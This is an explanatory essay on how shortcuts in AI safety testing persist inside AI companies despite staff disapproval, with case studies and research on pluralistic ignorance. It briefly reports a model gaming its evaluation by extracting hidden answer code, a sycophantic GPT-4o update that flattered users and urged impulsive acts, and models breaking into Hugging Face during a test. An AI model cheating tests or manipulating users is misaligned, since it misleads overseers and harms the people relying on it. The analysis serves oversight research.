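# How unsafe practices persist in AI companies when few staff endorse them

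## What it means for a practice to persist without endorsement

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, test them for dangerous abilities before release, largely under rules the companies write themselves. Even so, developers sometimes cut an evaluation short, leave a test unmonitored or release a model early, sometimes while many of the people involved privately think it wrong. Often such a practice continues because somebody wants it to. But it can also continue when hardly anyone approves of it, and this can happen in several different ways that look much the same from outside.

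There is little evidence on this from inside AI companies. Company documents describe how a release should go, and news reports describe some releases that went differently. Evidence of what staff privately thought is mostly missing, so the theory relies on evidence from other organisations and from laboratory experiments.

### From training to launch

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's development and release into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, it goes to people and organisations outside the company. A model needs to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

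OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the launch decision in more detail. It is the company's safety framework, meaning its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so these are the steps as they stood in April 2025:

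1. Staff run a set of automated tests on the model, with scores fixed in advance that would suggest a dangerous level of capability.
2. They compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments.
3. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it wants more evidence it can ask for a "deep dive", such as experts attacking the model to find its weaknesses, a laboratory study or a test by an outside evaluator.
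4. For a model over the threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends launching, testing further or adding protection.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board may reverse the decision.

The people in step 5 have a good deal of power over the people in step 3. They appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. They can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", to use the framework's word. Ordinary employees may ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected breaches of the rules.

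Amazon's arrangement is broadly similar. Its evaluators report any model that exceeds a threshold to the executive in charge of building it, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leadership then decides whether to go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 10 per cent on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk.

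These procedures have real effects. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that its model Astra had reached the highest threshold for cyberattack capability and so needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wanted more time to meet its own standards.

Still, a step can be missed at many points. Someone has to decide whether an updated model differs enough to need the tests. The tests should use the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses and the best available supporting software, but a weaker set-up takes less work and tends to give more reassuring scores. Teams also have to respond to alerts during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that teams should pause an activity if they cannot establish within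 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A team can break this rule just by letting the run continue past that limit.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies increasingly use their best models to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight. For launch decisions, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to writing down why the remaining risk is acceptable, but lets it choose whether to consult external experts. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has now agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal models and systems.

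Working safely takes money and time. OpenAI's tighter monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security, and the company's stricter security standards have delayed its research. People can therefore be tempted to take shortcuts even without bad motives.

### Shortcuts, endorsement and compliance

A shortcut is a step in evaluation, testing or release that someone skips, shortens or weakens contrary to the organisation's own rules or its members' considered judgement. This definition relies on internal standards because no common external standard exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk more consistently with one another.

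A shorter safety test is not necessarily a shortcut. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, responded that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". If software now does in four days what people used to do in four weeks, and the evaluators agree that it does, nothing is missing. But if the evaluators think half the useful tests were dropped, the shorter review is a shortcut, however the company describes it.

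The definition mentions members' judgement as well as rules because rules have gaps. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes a September 2026 post in which OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI listed them among the processes it had introduced. Someone who dropped a safety case while it was still an aspiration would have broken no rule. Whether that was a shortcut would depend on what the people doing the work thought the model needed.

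Three further terms describe what those people think and do.

Endorsement is a member's private judgement that a practice is right. Compliance is going along with the practice, whatever one privately thinks. Perceived endorsement is a member's estimate of how many colleagues endorse it. An outsider can usually see only compliance. Learning whether members endorse a practice requires asking them privately, and learning how many colleagues they think endorse it requires a second question, which people seldom think to ask. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose models, counts it as a good sign if staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Such answers are useful, but they don't measure perceived endorsement.

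A practice persists without endorsement, then, when three conditions hold:

1. It falls below the organisation's own standard or its members' considered judgement.
2. Most of the people involved privately reject it.
3. It continues.

The people "involved" are those who carry out, check or approve the step. "Continues" means that the step happens more than once, so a rushed launch becomes a practice only when the next launch follows the same plan.

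### A team of ten

A hypothetical team of ten people evaluates models before release. Their company used to give them four weeks and now gives them one. Eight of the ten privately think one week is too short, but each of the eight believes that only three of the other nine agree. Each would object only if they expected at least five supporters, so none of them objects.

Each of the eight has a threshold of five, meaning they will object only if at least five others do. Each thinks only three colleagues agree with them, so all eight keep quiet. In fact, seven do. If the eight knew this and could count on one another to speak, they would all object.

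All ten staff members follow the practice, but only two endorse it. Each of the other eight believes that six of their nine colleagues endorse it.

The silence then does further damage. Call one of the eight Ana. Her guess of three amounts to giving each of her nine colleagues a one-in-three chance of sharing her view. Suppose that she also expects a colleague who disagrees with the plan to say so at a given meeting half the time (an extra assumption, there only to make the arithmetic possible). The meeting passes without a word. For any one colleague, the chance of disagreeing and holding back was 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the chance of being content was 2/3. The probability that a silent colleague shares Ana's view is therefore

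(1/6) ÷ (1/6 + 2/3) = 1/5,

and her estimate drops from 3 colleagues to 1.8. After a second silent meeting the probability is 1/9 and she expects one ally. She has seven.

Ana's method is sound, but she was wrong to assume that dissenters speak up half the time. She and every other dissenter in the room said nothing, so the silence carried no information. With the correct figure, zero, her estimate would have stayed at three instead of falling, though three is still too low for her to speak.

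The team's manager has even less information. He hears no objections from the ten people, takes this for agreement, and writes one week into the plan for the next launch.

### Five ways to get the same silence

Misjudged colleagues are only one way to end up here. The same team could arrive at the same place by any of five mechanisms:

1. Misjudged colleagues: the eight each think that they are in a minority, as above, which is the situation that psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.
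2. Silence: the eight know perfectly well that they are eight, but expect that speaking up would be useless or would cost them.
3. Shifting standards: the company went from four weeks to three and then to two without any harm that anyone noticed, so one week, though still too short in the view of the eight, looks like a small step from last time and hardly worth a fight.
4. Divided responsibility: each of the ten drops a few tests from their own part and assumes that someone further up is adding up the gaps, which nobody is.
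5. Competition: everyone from the newest tester to the chief executive thinks one week too short, and they launch anyway because a rival is about to and no company wants to be the only one that waits.

The paperwork could be identical in all five versions: a week of tests, a report with ten names on it, no written objection, and a launch. The versions differ in how they respond to change. For example, if the team learns how many of its members actually endorse the practice, the first version may well end at the next meeting, but the second will continue because everyone already knew the number.

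Language about "culture" tends to blur whether staff endorse a practice. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Even if a court upheld this allegation in full, the phrase would fit a company whose staff approve of the priority as well as one whose staff mostly hate it.

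Existing work on AI companies covers some of the five much better than others. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) names four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy (division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from those who decide, without anyone hiding it) and the erosion of independent oversight. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an essay on what the field could learn from industrial disasters, adds cultures of "no bad news", permanent rush and weak internal controls. Between them, these lists touch on silence, shifting standards, divided responsibility and competition, but neither includes people misreading one another's private views. Both works also draw mainly on disasters elsewhere, such as the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Boeing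 737 MAX crashes, and Barkett and colleagues claim only that their cases show how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure.

In practice the mechanisms mix. Someone who thinks that she is in a minority of four will also expect speaking up to go badly.

### Three hard cases

Suppose first that a few leaders endorse the practice and the rest obey. The two people who are happy with one week are the head of the team and the executive above her. This case counts as persistence without endorsement because the practice continues even though the evaluators judge the week too short and most of those involved reject it.

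The definition includes plain obedience, but it does not cover every unpopular order from management, because the order has to weaken a safety step and the objection has to be a considered one. Counting only the person who decides as "involved" would be worse. Under the 2025 framework, the final decision at OpenAI belongs to the chief executive or a delegate, so every launch in the company's history would count as unanimously endorsed. The eight may know exactly where everybody stands and misjudge nothing, so the question in this case is why they comply.

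Members who once objected and no longer do are a harder case, because they may still disagree. If the eight complained at the first two launches, got nowhere and gave up, their private view is unchanged and the practice still counts. If by the fifth launch they have come to think that one week is fine, the second condition fails. The practice persisted without endorsement for a while but now has it, even if the written rule is still four weeks.

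If staff come to support a shorter testing period they once disliked, their reasons matter. New software that covers the old tests in a week is a good reason, but four launches without a disaster is a poor one, particularly if the dropped tests were the ones that would have found the problem. Accepting a departure from a safety standard merely because nothing bad followed is called normalisation of deviance, and it is one way a practice that nobody liked gains real supporters.

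The last case is a sincere but mistaken belief that the practice is safe, as when ten evaluators wrongly think that one week is enough. This may be the most dangerous of the three cases, but it does not count as persistence without endorsement, because the members endorse the practice. Comparing private opinions would only make them more confident. They need better evidence, or an outsider who doesn't share the belief.

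Challenger is the usual illustration. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986 after seals in its booster rockets failed. According to Barkett and colleagues, the engineers and managers who authorised the launch "sincerely believed" it was safe, which would put the case outside the definition. But they also report that engineers at Morton Thiokol, a contractor on the boosters, argued against the launch the night before because of the cold and were overruled. Whether Challenger counts therefore depends on what share of the people involved objected, and on how many of their colleagues agreed with them but kept quiet.

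## Documented shortcuts in evaluation, testing and release

Nobody knows how many people privately objected in the Challenger case, and the same is true of almost every case from the AI industry. Journalists and the companies themselves have established what happened to a fair number of tests since 2024, but they have established much less about who objected. Unlike the Challenger case, though, this evidence comes from AI companies and the people who test their models.

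### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o (GPT-4 Omni) in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the newspaper's three sources said that leaders had set the launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the testing began.

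OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. An unnamed representative of the preparedness team said that staff had completed all the tests, but on a compressed timeline, which was "just not the best way to do it". The representative added that the company was rethinking its approach.

The two sides agree on quite a lot, but differ on whether compressing a test makes it worse. If every test ran, OpenAI may not have broken any of its own rules. GPT-4o's testing still looks like a shortcut by the judgement of the people involved, since even someone speaking for the team thought it was the wrong way to work. It is unknown how many colleagues shared that view. No one outside the company could make OpenAI take longer. The White House told the Post that it expected companies to honour their voluntary commitments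 on testing, but, as the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* pointed out, doing so was up to the companies.

GPT-4o was apparently not the last model to get a short test. The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, with fewer resources as well, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes had less than a week by 2025. "It's reckless," said one person who was testing models at the time. Johannes Heidecke answered the reports of shorter safety reviews in April 2025 by pointing to automation.

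The story also contained two complaints about method, which are more useful than the headline because automation cannot explain them away.

The first concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised material. Evaluators do this to learn what a determined user could get out of a model. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report for its model o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result on a biological task only for the older GPT-4o, so it was unclear how newer models would have done after fine-tuning. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents what it does. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the concern of some researchers inside the company, who reportedly thought OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for help with biological weapons.

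The other complaint was that staff tested checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during a model's development. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. How much this matters depends on what changed after the test, which outsiders cannot see. The practice continued at least for outside testers, who received early checkpoints of GPT-5, according to OpenAI.

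Most of these critics were anonymous, but METR, an organisation that measures what frontier models can do, was not. It wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 before release "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. This is worrying because a test that underestimates dangerous capabilities can make a model seem safer than it is.

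But testing time has not shrunk with every model. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release later in 2025. These figures (six months, one week, a few days, four weeks) can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The week for GPT-4o covered OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risk, while METR's four weeks are how early one outside group got access. The figures support the claim that some people had far less time than their predecessors, but we can't tell from them how much the total effort fell, or whether it fell at all.

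By July 2026 some testers were again saying they had only days to test a model, where they used to have weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* appeared shortly after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test. Researchers told Axios that they often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits, so they couldn't test for the full time they were given. Hard tests had also become expensive. The head of one evaluation company said that running a difficult hacking test responsibly would require buying unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

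Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said outside testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." If he is right, testers have a reason to complain less than they would like.

More time for testing would not solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

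METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI capabilities. A team can therefore complete a test as planned and still have to base its conclusion on other evidence. Whether that evidence is good enough for a launch is a matter of judgement, which a tight deadline can impair without leaving a gap in the paperwork.

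### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the clearest account of a company going ahead despite its testers' doubts. It describes an update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and made GPT-4o sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

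OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rating their answers and making answers like the highly rated ones more likely. For this update, staff had added a rating based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with several other changes. Each change looked like an improvement when tested separately. Together they seem to have weakened the main rating, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and a rating based on their clicks can reward it.

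Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence on how the model behaved:

1. Automated tests on fixed sets of questions, which generally looked good.
2. An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
3. The impressions of expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

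Those in charge at OpenAI then had to decide whether what the company called "subjective flags" justified holding back an update with good scores, and they chose to launch it. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said of its decision to launch that "this was the wrong call."

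It is less obvious that this launch was a shortcut. The safety tests that could block it dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and a bad personality was not formally a reason to stop, so going ahead broke no rule. OpenAI did not reveal how many testers had doubts or whether any wanted to delay the launch, and someone can find a model slightly off and still be content to release it. Some testers were bothered by a change in tone and style, but the testers had not identified the fault.

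Some of the testers in this case did speak up, and the people deciding heard them, so silence cannot fully explain the launch. The deciders overruled the testers because they gave more weight to the data supporting a launch than to the testers' impressions. OpenAI later promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the A/B results look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight.

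Companies seldom volunteer that they overrode their own experts and were wrong, so OpenAI's admission that it did is believable. However, OpenAI chose what to include, a week after the event, and no tester has publicly given a matching account.

### Which version takes the test

A company can also weaken an evaluation by choosing what to submit. Meta did something close to this in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download.

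LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta gave Maverick a rating of 1417 but attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. Meta described the experimental version in its own materials as "optimized for conversationality", according to a report in The Verge preserved in the AI Incident Database.

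LMArena objected within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and changed its policies. Neowin reported that when LMArena tested the unmodified Maverick, the model ranked below rivals that were already months old.

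Meta's defence had some merit. A spokesperson said that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants", and an executive denied that it had manipulated the model to raise its scores. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions. Meta had also disclosed that the tested version differed from the released one, though in small print under the score.

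Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, gave a much harsher judgement later, as he left Meta to found his own company. The Decoder quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit." He said the team used different versions of the model for different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was so upset that he sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Named insiders like LeCun are rare in this field, but he had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving the company. His account is good evidence of how Meta's leadership reacted, but not of what the team did.

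If he is right about both, the chief executive did not endorse the practice once he knew of it. No public evidence settles whether the engineers had ever liked it. LMArena measures popularity, not danger, so the Llama 4 case is at most loosely comparable to a skipped safety test. But a developer allowed to choose which version evaluators see could easily use the same technique to obtain a reassuring safety result, just as Meta obtained a flattering rating.

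### Reports that come late or not at all

Outsiders usually learn about a developer's tests from the system card, or model card, a report on tests and risks that the developer publishes with a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, but didn't publish a card for it until April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

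The companies may have tested the models, but because the model cards were late, the public used the models for some weeks without being able to tell. Little is known about what staff at Google or xAI thought of the delays, so these cases provide some evidence about disclosure but almost none about whether staff endorsed the practice.

OpenAI's usual practice for reporting safety tests also leaves a gap for smaller updates. The company wrote in 2025 that it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". The sycophantic update to GPT-4o did not count as one, and OpenAI later admitted that it had said too little in the release notes about what had changed. It promised to list known limitations for smaller updates as well.

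Reports published at launch omit models that never launch, which is a more serious gap. The concern Charnock and colleagues raised about companies' internal use of models has since become more pressing. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has argued that a capable, misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a report published on launch day comes after the period when it was most needed.

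Outside evaluators fill part of this gap, on terms that the developers largely set. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes open questions about the field's independence. METR disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

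### What staff privately think

All these cases leave open what most employees thought. Two large collections of private opinion come closest to an answer.

In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported concerns that AI company employees had shared in confidence with Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department had commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI. Gladstone had spoken with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee complained of a "lax approach to safety" at their company, which they attributed to a desire not to slow the work. Another thought their company could not contain the kind of AI it expected to build soon. A person with direct knowledge of one developer judged that it was gaming its evaluations by adjusting models to pass questions it knew in advance.

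In one passage, Gladstone comes close to measuring whether staff endorsed a specific practice. It wrote that security at many leading developers was inadequate against a sophisticated thief "by the private judgment of many of their own technical staff". Gladstone did not name the companies or say how many staff held this view. The 200 experts were not all employees, so that figure is not a count of worried staff.

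The second collection, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

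OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

This is strong evidence that employees were alarmed, but weak evidence that the companies took shortcuts. The sources were talking about models that the companies had not released, so on the central question the companies' conduct was consistent with the employees' worries. Some of the alarm was also public. Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An employee who reads that knows that at least one senior colleague is worried about the general pace, but still doesn't know what their immediate colleagues think about cutting next month's evaluation to a week.

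IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the Axios report did not name the employees. Anonymity is a reasonable protection and doesn't make a source wrong, but it prevents readers from checking what each person was in a position to know. The larger problem is that reporters hear from the employees who choose to talk, so the number of worried sources doesn't show how common the worry is among staff. Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. At the first, 100 employees are worried and a quarter of them talk to a journalist. At the second, 600 are worried and one in 24 talks. The journalist has 25 worried sources at each company and could write the same article about both, although the worried employees are a small minority at the first and a majority at the second.

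Such reports may understate the problem or exaggerate it, and the direction and size of the error are unknown. Gladstone's chief executive said that many of the people who confided in him expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they went public. If that fear keeps others silent, two dozen sources may represent many more people with similar concerns.

People who have left are easier to quote by name, but they are no more representative. Those who object most strongly have the most reason to leave, and each departure makes the remaining staff look more contented. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Coverage of the GPT-4o tests quoted William Saunders, who had said he "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI". He had left OpenAI in February 2024, three months before the launch, so his remark is evidence of why he left, not of what happened during that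 week of testing.

An anonymous survey of everyone who worked on a given release could avoid most of these problems if it asked respondents about their colleagues' views as well as their own. If any AI company has run one on a specific shortcut, the results do not appear to be public. Gladstone and Axios don't fill this gap, because neither reports a percentage of staff or what employees believed about one another.

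Outsiders are not well placed to run such a survey. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of another safety group said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

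Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar it from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

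## Misjudging colleagues' views and enforcing a practice one rejects

Terms like Apollo's make it hard for outsiders to learn what employees of an AI company think of a practice. The employees may not know either, because each has to guess colleagues' opinions from what they say and do at work, and a whole group can guess wrong in the same direction.

The main studies of this mistake deal with students, company directors and simulated populations, so applying their findings to AI companies requires a fairly large extrapolation.

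### What counts as pluralistic ignorance

*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) describes pluralistic ignorance as a situation in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but wrongly assume that most others accept it. The team of ten meets both conditions. If only three of its members objected and each thought they were in a minority, they would be right, so it would not be a case of pluralistic ignorance.

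Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a site that draws on campus surveys by psychology students, defines the term more loosely, as any significant gap between a group's average attitude and what members believe the average to be. A team in which eight of ten people object and everyone guesses six would qualify. But the objectors on that team don't think they are outnumbered, so their error would explain little about why the practice persists, and the stricter definition is more useful here.

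Several other things look similar.

In the simplest case, people conform by conviction, following a practice because they think it is right. They may have picked up that belief from others. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) discusses herd behaviour, in which people who are unsure copy others who seem to know better. A new tester with no idea how long an evaluation should take might settle on a week because the senior staff did. She has no disagreement to hide, whereas someone in a state of pluralistic ignorance privately disagrees but copies the others for their approval.

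In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink to describe a close-knit group valuing unanimity so much that it stops examining its decisions properly. Groupthink overlaps with pluralistic ignorance, since members may keep quiet about their doubts and overestimate how much everyone agrees. But it is mainly a theory of bad reasoning, and members often end up believing in the plan.

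The Abilene paradox is closer. Jerry Harvey, a management scholar, described it in 1974 with a story about his own family, who drove to Abilene, Texas, for a meal on a very hot day. Afterwards they discovered that none of them had wanted to go, including the person who suggested it. The paradox is an outcome in which a group does what its members don't want because they have misled one another about their wishes. Pluralistic ignorance is the mistaken belief that can produce this outcome, but it can also exist without it, for example if the eight testers misjudge one another's views but the manager restores the four weeks for some other reason.

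### How the mistake arises

A student writing on a Princeton University website gives the example of new students who try hard to look as if they fit in while gauging how well everyone else fits in. Each takes the other students' behaviour as proof that those students belong, but attributes their own identical behaviour to not wanting to stand out.

The same thing can happen to Ana and her colleagues:

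1. Nobody objects to the one-week plan, including Ana.
2. She knows why she kept quiet. She was being careful.
3. She doesn't know why the others kept quiet, and the obvious explanation is that they have no objection.
4. The other seven objectors look at Ana, and draw the same conclusion about her.

The error is in steps 2 and 3, where Ana attributes her own compliance to her situation but everyone else's to their opinions. Willer and colleagues link this to correspondence bias, the tendency to assume that people's private beliefs match their public behaviour.

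Some arithmetic shows how Ana could arrive at her guess that three colleagues agree with her. Suppose she begins with no idea what they think and gives each an even chance of rejecting the plan. She then sees all nine go along with it. If she believes that people who reject a plan go along with it only half the time, the probability that a compliant colleague rejects it is

(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3,

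which makes three out of nine.

But Ana rejects the plan and is going along with it herself. If she allowed for the same caution in her colleagues, her estimate would stay at four and a half. She could also treat her own opinion as evidence. Someone who starts out thinking that every possible share of objectors is equally likely, and then meets one objector, should expect two-thirds of the rest to object too. That is six colleagues, one more than the five Ana needs, so she would speak up. One opinion is a tiny sample, but Ana is ignoring the only private opinion on the team that she can observe.

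### Students, directors and vegetarians

The best-known evidence comes from four studies of drinking at an American university, published by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller in 1993. The studies compared students' own attitudes to alcohol with their estimates of other students' attitudes. In all four, students believed they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student was. Students can't, on average, be less comfortable than the average student, so they must have been misjudging one another. One of the studies found the same gap when students compared themselves with their friends.

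Another study followed students over a semester. The men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly thought was the norm, but the women's did not. So misjudging other people's opinions can sometimes change one's own. If the same happened on a testing team, a practice that nobody endorsed at first would slowly gain some support.

Students may have played down how much they liked drinking when a researcher asked, which would exaggerate the gap. It is also hard to prove that the mistaken belief causes the drinking. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) noted that few studies of friends' influence on drinking had directly addressed cause and effect, and went on to test what happens when students learn of the mistake.

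A historical review, *Pluralistic ignorance*, traces the idea to the social psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s and finds that it took more than 75 years to reach management research. One of the management studies, *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005), is about as close as this research gets to an AI company's launch meeting. To examine why companies stick with strategies that are doing badly, Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors, the board members who are supposed to judge strategy independently, at more than 200 midsized public companies.

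According to a summary in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, outside directors of struggling companies tended to keep their doubts to themselves when no one else on the board voiced any. Their silence led other directors to stay quiet too, and the companies carried on as before. Each director underestimated how many of the others shared their concerns.

Westphal and Bednar also found that this was most likely on boards whose members had few friendships with one another and differed in gender, education or work background. This finding is hard to square with the view that groupthink keeps boards silent, because groupthink is supposed to afflict groups that are too close. Benoît Monin, a psychologist who studies pluralistic ignorance, found this the most thought-provoking part of the study. He and Westphal agree that social ties can encourage or suppress doubts, and that researchers don't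 yet know when each happens.

The directors were experienced people whose job was to raise concerns, so professional duty evidently doesn't prevent this error. But the evidence comes from a survey rather than an experiment, so it can't rule out other explanations. Directors may find it easier to admit doubts once a strategy has visibly failed, and those who keep quiet may also have other motives, such as wanting to stay on the board.

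The magazine also describes a smaller case from Denver in the 1990s. An outspoken board member of a public health group urged it to run an illegal needle exchange. Mary Seawell, the group's vice president, and the seven other board members disliked the idea but didn't say so through months of meetings about it. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," she recalled. When she finally spoke, several others quickly agreed with her. The conflict that followed with the outspoken member eventually led to the end of the group.

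Centola and colleagues discuss a survey by James Kitts (2003) of five vegetarian housing cooperatives whose residents publicly enforced dietary rules and privately broke them. Residents overestimated the support for the rules. Their estimates were more accurate where the social structure encouraged close local contact, apparently because people are more willing to admit to a friend that they have eaten meat.

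None of these studies shows that correcting people's beliefs would have ended the practice. A bad norm could survive even if everyone knew that everyone disliked it, because nobody wants to be the only person to break it. David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. They varied what participants knew about one another's preferences and found that uncertainty about these preferences was crucial for a bad norm to persist, as the theory of pluralistic ignorance predicts. Bad norms were also more likely to last when participants had more to gain from doing what others did.

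### Why people enforce a rule they dislike

Pluralistic ignorance alone should be fragile. In Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, one child's laugh ends the pretence. When someone objects and comes to no harm, the others learn that a colleague shares their doubts and that it can be safe to object, which makes them more willing to do so.

But real dissenters are often harmed by people who privately agree with them. One of Ana's fellow objectors might roll his eyes at a new colleague who asks for two more weeks, or joke that she has never shipped anything. This is false enforcement, pressing others to follow a norm one privately rejects. It is harder to explain than compliance, because people comply with a rule they dislike out of fear of disapproval, and it seems perverse for them to create more disapproval for others.

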